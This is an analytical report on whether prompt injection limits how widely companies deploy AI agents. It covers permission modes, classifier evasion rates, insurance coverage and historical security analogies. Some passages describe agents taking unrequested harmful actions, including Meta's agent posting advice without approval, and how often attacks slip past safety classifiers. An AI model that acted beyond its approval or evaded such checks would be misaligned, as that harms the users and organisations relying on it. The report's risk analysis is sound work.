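APRA found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. Firms often relied on written policies or checks after the event and could not technically prevent this. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* reports that in February 2026 the security company Bitsight detected OpenClaw running in sensitive industries, including finance. These users may not have been defying a ban, since some employers may have approved OpenClaw or not yet considered it. But bank employees often look for unapproved tools to speed up their work, so a written ban alone is unlikely to keep agents out.

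This demand suggests that restrictions reduce use, whatever the employer's reason for them. It also suggests that these employees care less about the risk than their employers do, perhaps because the employer would bear most of the loss.

A company can also respond to a ban by buying a different agent. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that Perplexity used its first developer conference to present its agent as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw. Perplexity evidently thought security would attract business customers. But an agent built for companies may be harder to hijack and still be unreliable. Axios also reports that an in-house agent at Meta posted advice without an employee's approval, which led to a security incident when another employee used the advice.

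Users of coding agents work round restrictions even more openly. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, and the share of users with such a rule was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned the checks off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

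These users mostly found the restriction inconvenient and gave up protection to save time, which suggests that fear of injection was not their main reason for limiting the agent. But they are not typical of all companies. Developers can reverse many of a coding agent's mistakes, and a developer who turns off the checks may not have considered an attack.

### Limits that vendors set and removed

Vendors sometimes restrict their own agents before customers do. When Anthropic began testing a browser agent in August 2025, it admitted only 1,000 subscribers, gave prompt injection as a main reason for caution, and blocked the agent from financial websites. It opened the agent to all paying subscribers within months, after further work on the agent's defences. This is one of the clearest cases of prompt injection delaying an agent's release, though the delay was short.

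On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses automatic checks, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

The change removed most approval requests but kept some limits. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own prohibitions or turn auto mode off.

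Anthropic justified the change partly by comparing sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison concerns the agent's own mistakes, and users who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't. Separately, the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past the classifier, which missed 12% of these synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

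OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, which OpenAI has since updated. A restricted mode can therefore cut the success rate of injections by about two-thirds without a new model, but a company worried about injection would still have reason to limit what Codex can reach.

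Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent evidence that it stops injection. He doubts that it could catch a malicious software package whose harmful step is disguised as an ordinary part of running tests. He therefore looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which restricts depth.

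### Did loosening the limits raise use?

Anthropic reports that on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is the most direct published evidence on what happens when a vendor loosens an agent's limits, but it is only a correlation. Early adopters may already have been the heaviest users, or their projects may suit long unattended sessions.

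Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, something other than fear of injection may have held those developers back. Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Removing that bottleneck would raise output even if there were no attackers. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks entirely. Engineers at Adobe still review their agents' finished changes.

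The August change allows a better comparison because Anthropic switched the default for Team customers while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Both groups could use the same models, so if use then grew faster among Team customers than among similar Enterprise customers, the new default was probably responsible.

Anthropic could separate security from convenience by looking at developers who had previously turned the checks off. Because they already had no approval requests, auto mode gave them more protection but saved them almost no time. If they then connected Claude Code to more sensitive systems, or let it read more material from strangers, fear of damage had probably been limiting its access. If the change was larger among those who let it read strangers' material than among those who kept it to private code, that would suggest they feared injection in particular.

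## Will insurers cover losses from hijacked agents?

A company that worries about hijacking can pay an insurer to bear part of the risk, rather than restrict its agent or bear the whole risk itself. Several insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover this kind of loss. But most companies still rely on older policies that don't mention agents, and they may not learn whether they're covered until they make a claim.

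### What insurance changes for the buyer

Insurance matters most when a loss is rare but large enough to ruin the company. In the earlier example, an agent with wide access and a 0.2% attack success rate causes one $5 million loss a century on average, or $50,000 a year. A large company can absorb a $5 million loss, but a firm with $3 million in assets can't, so it might refuse wide access even though the agent is worth $200,000 a year. Suppose an insurer offers full cover for $75,000 a year, enough to pay for the average loss plus the insurer's costs and profit. The firm still gains $125,000 a year, and a hijacking would no longer bankrupt it.

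If 2% of attacks succeed, the average loss is $500,000 a year. No insurer could charge less than that for long, and the agent isn't worth that much. Insurance can make a rare but ruinous loss bearable, but an agent that attackers hijack too often still isn't worth deploying.

### What makes a risk insurable

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense the traditional tests of insurability into six conditions:

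- losses happen by chance
- the insurer can estimate how likely and how large they are
- one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely
- the largest possible loss has a limit
- customers will pay a premium that covers the insurer's costs
- customers don't cause losses on purpose or become careless because they have cover

In their assessment, hallucination, in which a model states something false, meets all six. Prompt injection puts at least three under strain.

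Insurers have little loss history to estimate the risk from. None of the AI policies that Leung and colleagues studied has a published record of losses, and two of the main specialists, Armilla and AIUC, had been selling cover for less than two years. Security tests are a poor substitute because their results vary widely. Claude Opus 5's September attack success rates were 0.4% in one test and 18.21% in another. An agent that reads five hostile items a year and loses $5 million each time an attack succeeds would lose an average of $100,000 a year at the first rate and about $4.6 million at the second.

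*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses based on an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and what its customers stand to lose. Records of how often an agent moves money or opens confidential files could help an insurer estimate the possible damage. The insurer would learn much less from them about the agent's resistance to attack if few attackers had tried to hijack it.

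The second difficulty is that losses depend partly on how the customer set up the agent. Two companies using the same model can face very different risks if only one lets it email strangers. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge both an average price. The careful company may then decline to buy, leaving the insurer with the riskier customers. Even a thorough inspection may soon be out of date, since a company can give its agent access to the customer database the day after the policy starts.

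A prompt injection attack could also hit many of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one above, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. Each year it collects $75 million in premiums and expects ten claims, costing $50 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed premiums in only about one year in twenty. But if all the firms use the same model and a new attack works on a fifth of them in one week, the insurer owes $1 billion, or more than 13 years of premiums.

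*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. It notes that employees fall for phishing too, but that their minds, unlike AI models, are not all updated at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thought the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

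Leung and colleagues treat the failure of a widely used model as a separate threat from the lethal trifecta, and judge that losses from the trifecta are independent. That seems too optimistic. Some attack templates in the Gray Swan competition worked on several developers' models, so a single successful attack could lead to claims from many customers.

### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, using public material available up to May 2026. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer expressly covered the threat, expressly excluded it, left it unclear or had taken no public position, then settled disagreements by discussion. Language models helped find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions.

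| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered (affirmative cover) | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear (silent AI exposure) | 127 | 27.5% |
| Expressly excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found | 969 | – |

These figures are based on insurers' public statements, not on the claims they pay. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract. They describe the 52.7% as an upper bound and expect that a study of actual contracts would find much less express cover.

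The percentage also depends on which products they chose. Fourteen of the 26 were new AI products or additions to existing policies, six were older kinds of insurance and six were exclusions. A start-up's policy with few customers counts as much as ordinary cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues looked at insurers' exposure instead and reported that, as of March 2026, over 90% of the risk from agents sat in policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude it. Both findings can be right if insurers advertise plenty of AI cover but few companies have bought it.

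No product in the study expressly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta. Policies usually cover events, and the trifecta is a way of setting up an agent, so the omission is less alarming than it sounds. A fire policy covers a fire in a wooden house without listing wooden walls as an insured event, though the insurer can charge more for them. Leung and colleagues found no public sign that insurers charge more for agents with the trifecta, and advise companies to remove one part of it before relying on insurance.

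The researchers also included the hijacking of a browser agent, which can follow from the trifecta. They counted five products that expressly cover it: ordinary cyber insurance and policies from AIUC, Coalition, Testudo and Apollo. Two exclusions rule it out. So some insurers are willing, at least in public, to cover a hijacking.

The coverage insurers advertise may have little to do with which losses are common. Leung and colleagues mention a companion study that matched the threats they examined to 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products expressly cover model drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

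### Exclusions in some policies, new cover in others

Many American insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms written by Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation. The third applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the forms, but an insurance lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely they applied until policies came up for renewal.

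Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. That definition would cover most agents. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Leung and colleagues judged that Berkley's exclusion applied to 39 of their 55 threats, while Verisk's forms, read narrowly, excluded three.

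Fear of injection is probably not the main reason for these exclusions. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, links the exclusions for directors to risks that can arise without an attacker: regulators' investigations, claims of biased hiring, and investors' claims that companies misled them about AI.

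By contrast, insurers have mostly not added AI exclusions to cyber policies, the most natural place to cover a hijacking. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), an August Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, found that insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their wording, mostly to clarify how existing cover applies to AI. Some executives said the industry was discussing narrow exclusions, for instance for a single model's failure that causes losses at many companies.

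Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) explains that losses remain covered when AI contributes to an incident the policy already insures. Beazley released this clarification on 18 September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). It makes clear that a policy covering phishing still applies when a criminal uses AI to write the email. It helps less when a company's own agent obeys a stranger, because the company still has to show that the policy insures the incident. Beazley also added cover for income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system because of performance problems, according to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026).

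Other insurers have written policies specifically for AI. Armilla launched its cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC followed in July 2025 with cover of up to $50 million for losses caused by agents. Coalition, a cyber insurer, instead widened its existing policies. Gangcuangco reports in *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement* that the insurer's definition of a security failure now includes incidents triggered by AI.

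The policy that comes closest to covering prompt injection is one that Cowbell launched on 10 November for small and medium-sized American businesses. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy names "adversarial manipulation" of an AI tool as a trigger and may pay for money lost directly as a result. It also covers an agent that exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, so a customer might not have to prove there was an attacker.

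However, all three example claims that Cowbell published involve mistakes. One agent misreads approval records and pays cancelled orders, another gets stuck in a loop and runs up charges, and a third files tax returns using old rates. Cowbell may have picked examples that small firms would recognise, but it evidently expects cover for ordinary errors to help sell the policy.

### One theft under three policies

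Suppose a prompt injection in an invoice hijacks the agent used by Priya, the bookseller. The agent pays the attacker $60,000 and emails out a list of 8,000 customers. Priya has cyber, crime and general liability insurance, but no policy written for AI.

| Policy | The stolen $60,000 | The leaked customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Possibly, if it includes payment fraud | Probably, but open to dispute |
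| Crime | Possibly | No |
| General liability | No | Unlikely |

Priya's cyber policy is the most likely to pay for investigating the leak and notifying customers. But most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, and Priya gave the agent its access herself. The insurer could argue that nobody broke in, and Priya could reply that the attacker took control of the agent without her permission. Leung and colleagues say it is unsettled whether an injection counts as unauthorised access. She would be safer with a policy that covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, however it happened.

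She may also have to prove there was an attack. If she hasn't kept the invoice and the agent's logs, the theft could look like a malfunction. Snape warns in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that manipulated prompts may blur the line between a cyber event and an operational failure. Even a valid claim might not be paid in full, because insurers often set a low limit for AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million of cover that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

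Crime insurance covers stolen money, but often only if the theft happened in a particular way. Cover for "social engineering" usually requires that a criminal deceived an employee, and Priya's agent isn't an employee. Cover for "computer fraud" may require that the use of a computer directly caused the loss. American courts have disagreed about whether this includes cases where a fake email persuaded staff to send money. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the oil company Apache, and in 2018 another upheld one by the software company Medidata. Priya's claim might be stronger than Apache's, since no person acted between the false message and the payment. But the insurer could argue that her own agent made the payment with her authority.

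General liability insurance covers other people's claims against Priya for injury or damage, so it would not replace her $60,000. If customers sued over the leak, the policy probably wouldn't pay, either because it didn't treat data as property or because it excluded data breaches, as many American policies have since 2014. Verisk's new exclusion would therefore change little for her, though it would give the insurer another reason to deny the claim.

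The same theft could therefore leave Priya with a partial payment from one insurer and disputes with two others. Kenneally (2026) found in *Artificial Insurance* that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to significant harms specific to AI. A policy like Cowbell's would fit Priya's losses much better, but she would have to know she needed it and pay for it on top of the others.

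### Can insurers hold back adoption?

A lack of insurance has held back a technology before. Trout and colleagues recount that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear power until insurance limited their possible losses. But a nuclear accident could have bankrupted any utility, whereas companies can limit their possible losses from an agent by giving it little access at first. Most companies also don't need an insurer's permission to use one.

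The large share of unclear cover suggests that insurance has not slowed the adoption of agents much so far. Companies have adopted them quickly without getting their insurers to spell out who would pay for a hijacking. Exclusions won't slow adoption either if nobody notices them. Fenwick describes insurers narrowing cover through revised definitions and application questions, which policyholders may not discover until they claim. Until then, they would take the same risks as before with less protection.

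The best evidence that buyers care about insurance comes from surveys that Trout and colleagues cite. Over 90% of business leaders in one survey wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. In another, about 60% admitted deliberately slowing their use of AI. Trout and colleagues connect the two results, but the leaders gave possible errors and malfunctions, not a lack of insurance, as their reason. Trout works for AIUC, which sells such insurance, although the co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities.

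Stronger evidence would be a company that cancelled an agent, or removed its access to customer records, because an insurer refused to cover the agent. But if the insurer refused because the agent made too many mistakes, better resistance to injection wouldn't have changed the insurer's decision.

An audit might make cover easier to get. AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents. The audit could help insurers tell careful customers from careless ones, and a company selling an agent could show the certificate to wary buyers. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that AIUC both certifies and insures agents. AIUC therefore has a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay if a certified agent fails, but it also has a commercial reason to certify more customers.

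An audit can't show how an agent would fare against attacks developed after it, so Trout and colleagues recommend repeated testing and monitoring throughout the policy term. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If that works, insurance could reduce losses as well as pay for them.

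### What happened with multi-factor authentication

Insurers could have more influence by setting conditions than by refusing cover. After ransomware losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, cyber insurers raised their prices and began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Companies without it could face higher premiums, get less cover or be refused cover altogether. Many companies that had put it off for years introduced it to keep their insurance.

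Insurers also enforced the condition. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy. The demand's effect on losses is harder to determine. Ransomware claims eased in 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also disrupted some criminal groups.

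The demand did little to slow technology adoption. Companies kept their email and remote access and added a login step, which was cheap and let employees do the same work as before. Insurers also knew what to ask for, because they were already familiar with attackers using stolen passwords to break in.

Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy. An insurer could require a filter on incoming text, but adaptive attackers get past filters. Restricting what an agent can do is more dependable. Snape reports that CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, says insurers are watching whether agents have only the permissions they need, whether safeguards apply before high-impact actions, and whether companies can detect abnormal behaviour. Cowbell similarly considers how much autonomy an agent has and how closely the business monitors it.

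If insurers turned these questions into firm conditions, they could directly limit how deeply companies adopt agents. A company might have to get a person's approval for every new payee, or keep agents that read strangers' email away from customer records. But an insurer that covers agents' mistakes as well as attacks would want most of the same limits even if injection stopped working.

Insurers would also need better information to choose the right conditions. Starting in the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance, and that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. New monitoring equipment also helped reduce deaths. Insurers have no comparable collection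 of claims from hijacked agents, and Trout and colleagues warn that competition discourages them from sharing the data they have.

Competition also makes it hard for one insurer to be strict, because a customer who dislikes its conditions can buy from another. This stopped being an obstacle in cyber insurance when ransomware losses grew so large that most insurers tightened their terms at around the same time. Insurers may not demand strict limits on agents until hijackings cost them that much.

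## Did insecurity hold back earlier kinds of software?

Companies have seldom waited for new software to become secure before using it. Over the past thirty years they have moved records to rented servers, connected databases to public web pages and accepted card payments online, while criminals were exploiting known weaknesses. But vendors have also restricted or withdrawn some kinds of software after years of attacks, and few countries have used internet voting beyond trials. These cases help show how prompt injection might affect the adoption of agents only if security decided their outcomes, and often something else mattered more.

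### Cloud computing

Cloud computing means renting computing power or software that runs on a provider's machines. In 2009, security seemed to be the main obstacle to its adoption. For *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption*, Forrester surveyed more than 2,200 IT decision-makers in North America and Europe. About half (49% at large companies and 51% at smaller ones) gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using cloud computing. Only 3% of the large companies rented servers on a pay-per-use basis, about the same as a year earlier.

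Other surveys had similar results. Burt (2009) reported in *Security Key Concern in Cloud Computing, Unisys Survey Finds* that 51% of the 312 respondents to a survey by the IT services company Unisys named security and data privacy as their top concern. According to CRN's *IDC*, security was among the top three challenges in the research firm IDC's 2008 and 2009 surveys, along with availability and performance.

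Gartner (2010) put worldwide revenue from cloud services at $58.6 billion in 2009, which is hard to reconcile with Forrester's 3% because Gartner counted online advertising as a cloud service. APMdigest reports that advertising made up about 47% of the total in 2011. Revenue from rented infrastructure, which is closer to what Forrester asked about, was only $4.3 billion in 2011. It grew nearly sixfold in five years, to $25.4 billion in 2016 (Gartner, 2017).

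Companies were slower to trust the cloud with their most important systems. Security Today's *Survey* (2010) reports that nearly half of 1,809 American IT professionals polled by ISACA, their professional body, thought the risks of cloud computing outweighed the benefits. Only 10% said their organisation planned to use it for mission-critical services. Gartner (2021) expected companies to spend $396 billion on public cloud services in 2021, which was still less than 17% of enterprise IT spending. Security may have caused some of the delay, but companies also had old systems that were expensive to move.

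Cloud providers added encryption and let outside auditors inspect them, and many customers came to doubt that their own server rooms were any safer. Theft remained possible, and customers still bear most of the loss when something goes wrong. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One's cloud storage. Capital One paid an $80 million fine but kept moving to the cloud, and it closed its last data centre in 2020.

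The surveys may have been right about 2009 but a poor guide to 2014. The forecast question about agents depends partly on the main reason companies give for withholding access, and the history of the cloud suggests that their answers can go out of date within a few years.

### Web applications and SQL injection

Most web applications, such as online shops, keep their records in a database, which makes them possible targets for SQL injection. A hackers' magazine described the attack in December 1998. Online sales then grew from under 1% of American retail in 2000 to more than 4% in 2010 and about 11% in 2019, according to the Census Bureau.

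SQL injection remained common throughout. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks the risks to web applications, put injection flaws at the top of its lists for 2010, 2013 and 2017. In 2008 criminals used SQL injection to break into Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops, and stole more than 100 million card numbers. Heartland paid card companies over $100 million in settlements. It stayed in business, and a competitor bought it in 2016 for about $4.3 billion.

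A single flaw could also hit many companies at once. In 2023 a criminal group found a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and used it to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Insurers fear this sort of event from a widely used AI model, but the MOVEit thefts did not deter companies from using web applications.

SQL injection has a reliable fix and prompt injection doesn't. But companies built web applications for years without applying the fix, so its existence can't be the main reason they were willing to build them. The fix mattered more after an attack, because a company that had lost data could repair its website and keep the same features. A company whose agent has been hijacked may have to remove some of the agent's access.

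### Card payments

A thief could intercept a card number on its way to an online shop, or make purchases with a number stolen elsewhere. In the mid-1990s Netscape built encryption into its web browser, which protected card numbers in transit but didn't stop thieves from using numbers stolen elsewhere.

In 1996 Visa and Mastercard proposed a stronger system called SET, which would have verified the buyer and hidden the card number from the shop. Buyers had to install special software and obtain a digital certificate, and hardly any did. Shops and banks instead screened out suspicious orders and relied on rules about who paid for fraud.

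Since the 1970s, American law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and around 2000 the card networks waived even that. When a customer disputes an online purchase, the bank usually takes the money back from the shop. Shops therefore had a strong reason to screen orders, and customers could buy from unfamiliar websites at little risk.

In annual surveys by the payment company CyberSource, American and Canadian merchants estimated that fraud cost them 3.6% of their online revenue in 2000 and 0.9% in 2010. Total losses still rose, from about $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion, because sales grew faster than the fraud rate fell.

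Card fraud fits the deployment rule well. Each loss is small, and there are so many that a shop can predict the yearly total and cover it through its prices. Shops can also reduce fraud by refusing to send goods when an order looks fraudulent. By contrast, a company that uses an AI agent usually bears the loss from an injection, but only the model's developer can train the model to resist injection.

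### Applets, ActiveX and Flash

Early browsers could display little more than text and pictures, so developers extended them with other software. Java applets, which arrived in 1995, were small programs that a browser downloaded and ran inside a restricted area called a sandbox. Microsoft's ActiveX controls could do anything on the computer that the user could, once the user agreed to run them. Flash played animations, games and most early web video. Attackers used all three to take over computers.

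Java applets had lost to JavaScript before the worst attacks. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) observes that JavaScript had become the main way to make web pages interactive. Despite its name, JavaScript has little in common with Java and was designed specifically for web documents. Few popular websites needed Java by January 2013, when the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable it in their browsers. The next month, Facebook and Apple disclosed that attackers had used Java to infect employees' computers.

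ActiveX worked only on Windows and mainly in Internet Explorer, so it was a poor choice for reaching people on phones. Microsoft left it out of its Edge browser, released in 2015. South Korean banks and shops kept using it for years after most of the world had stopped, because national rules required encryption and certificates that browsers didn't support on their own. Its security flaws were just as serious there, but users had no easy alternative.

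Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone. In an open letter in 2010, its chief executive, Steve Jobs, listed Flash's security record among the reasons, along with crashes, battery life and poor support for touchscreens. But he said the most important reason was that Apple didn't want developers for its devices to depend on Adobe, the maker of Flash. Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in 2011.

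In 2014, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day. The share had fallen to 17% by July 2017, when Adobe announced that it would end support in 2020, according to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*. The Loop's *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today* (2018) reports that it was under 8% by early 2018. Google caused some of the fall by requiring websites, from late 2016, to ask Chrome users for permission to run Flash.

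*So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (Chromium Blog, 2017) describes HTML, the open standard that replaced Flash, as faster, safer and more power-efficient, and notes that it works on phones as well as desktop computers. Security was one of several advantages. Attackers had exploited Flash for years while most people used it, so insecurity alone had not been enough to remove it. But insecurity gave browser makers a good reason to remove Flash once websites could work without it.

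### Macros in files from the internet

A macro is a small program stored inside a document that automates a task, such as updating a spreadsheet. Criminals have put malicious macros in Microsoft Office files since the 1990s, and the Melissa virus spread around the world that way in 1999. Businesses kept using macros because they save a lot of work. The infected companies, rather than Microsoft, paid for the damage.

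For years Office only warned users about macros, which they could enable with one click. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, a step that Sophos says took 20 years. Microsoft started the change in April, paused it, and resumed it on 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. Some business versions did not get it until January 2023.

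Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Windows labels files that arrive from the internet, and Office blocks macros in files with that label. Office still runs macros that have a trusted publisher's digital signature or are in folders that a company has marked as trusted. Companies could already block macros from the internet before 2022 by changing a setting.

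Attackers moved to other methods even before most users had the new default. Between October 2021 and June 2022, their use of attachments with macros fell by about 66%, according to Proofpoint, which monitors email for such attacks. They increasingly sent compressed files, disk images and Windows shortcuts instead. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals testing one technique after another, none of which worked reliably for everyone. The block made one kind of attack much less useful, but malware still arrived by email.

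Security clearly caused this restriction, because Microsoft had no faster or cheaper replacement to promote and did not restrict macros in files from trusted sources. The forecast question is whether companies' use of agents shows the same split between internal and outside content.

Blocking macros from strangers did businesses little harm, however, because few people need to run a program that a stranger has emailed them. Many agents are useful because they handle strangers' documents, so a similar rule would do their owners much more harm.

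### Internet voting

In the American election of 2000, 84 voters in 21 states and 11 countries took part in a trial of internet voting. The Defense Department then planned a larger trial for 2004, called SERVE, in which members of the military, their families and Americans living abroad would be able to vote from an ordinary Windows computer. The $22 million project covered seven states and was expected to collect up to 100,000 votes.

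Four of the outside experts the department had asked to review SERVE published a report opposing it. On 30 January 2004 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, signed a memo cancelling its use in that year's election. The department said it could not ensure that the votes would be legitimate (Garamone, 2004, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*).

The four reviewers set out their case in *Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004). Election officials can't control voters' own computers, and malicious software on those computers could change votes without anyone noticing. Fraud with paper ballots is usually small in scale, but one attacker might alter tens of thousands of votes sent through SERVE. The weaknesses were in personal computers and the internet itself, so the reviewers saw no way to remove them by redesigning SERVE.

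Jefferson and colleagues also objected to running the trial to see what happened. An attack could change the result undetected, so a trial that seemed successful would prove little but still encourage wider use. Similar caution applies to the small recorded losses from prompt injection, since some attacks may go unnoticed.

The Christian Science Monitor's *New reports cast doubt on Internet voting* quotes the reviewers as saying that "E-commerce-grade security is not good enough for public elections." Supporters might reply that people already trusted the internet with their money, but cardholders can find a false charge on a statement and get a refund. Because the ballot is secret, voters get no such statement to check, and officials can't correct a compromised election with a refund.

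Experts have not changed their minds since. In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said that no current technology could guarantee the secrecy and security of ballots returned over the internet (*New Report Identifies Steps to Secure Americans' Votes*, 2018). They recommended against returning ballots this way until "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" exist (quoted in Verified Voting, 2024).

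In Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (January 2026), 21 computer scientists extended the case against internet voting to newer systems that let voters check whether their vote was recorded correctly. They argued that few voters would check, and that those who found a false vote could not prove it to officials. About thirty American states let some voters abroad return ballots electronically, so such advice has limited internet voting to a small group but has not ended it.

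Estonia, by contrast, introduced internet voting for everyone in 2005, when 9,287 people used it. In the 2023 parliamentary election, voters cast 312,182 votes online, 51.1% of the total, according to Envisioning's *Internet voting in national elections*. Estonians identify themselves with a national ID card that contains cryptographic keys. They can vote online more than once, and only the last vote counts, which gives some protection to voters who were pressured the first time.

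These measures do not answer all the objections. One of the 21 scientists, replying to a reader's comment, accepted that Estonia had long experience of resisting Russian cyberattacks. But the system still relies on honest officials and card makers, and attackers could target voters' own computers. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian ID cards. The government still allowed online voting in that autumn's local elections, and soon afterwards blocked the affected cards until their owners updated them.

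Institutions seem to explain the difference between Estonia and the United States more than technology does. *Internet voting in Estonia 2005–2019* links the rapid uptake to the country's highly developed digital state. *Creating trust and distrust in internet voting* (Romanov, 2026), which draws on expert interviews and a study of citizens' views, concludes that trust depends as much on political culture and open institutions as on how well the technology performs. Estonia has used internet voting for two decades while experts in the United States consider it too dangerous to try, so the severity of the flaw alone does not determine adoption.

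Estonia has limits too. *Estonia Blocks Phone Voting* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the country's Supreme Court overturned permission for voting by phone and tablet, because Apple's and Google's app stores would have distributed the software outside the state's control. Estonians can still vote by computer.

Switzerland allows internet voting only on a limited scale. Several cantons offered it until 2019, when they stopped because no system met the legal requirements, according to the *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*. Trials resumed in 2023 under rules that cap the share of the electorate that can take part. Swiss Post, which runs the current system, invited hackers to attack it in 2026 and said they found one high-risk issue but no critical flaws, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).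 Capping participation limits the damage from a successful attack, much as narrow permissions do for an agent.

### Products that left no record

All these technologies became well known, so they are a biased sample. When a company drops a product at the planning stage because it can't be made safe, it usually tells nobody. SERVE left a detailed record only because a government had commissioned a review and the reviewers published their objections.

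Suppose developers plan twenty insecure products. Managers drop ten early for security reasons. Of the rest, eight spread freely and two spread until their vendors restrict them. A historian who can find only the ten that reached the market will conclude that 80% of insecure products spread freely, when the true figure is 40%.

Mobile agents, an earlier kind of software agent, are a forgotten but well-documented failure. Researchers in the 1990s were excited about these programs, which would travel from one computer to another to do a job for their owner. A mobile agent might visit several online shops, run on each shop's computer, and return with the best price for an album. By 2000 one list included 72 systems for building mobile agents, but the field's main conference met for the last time in 2002.

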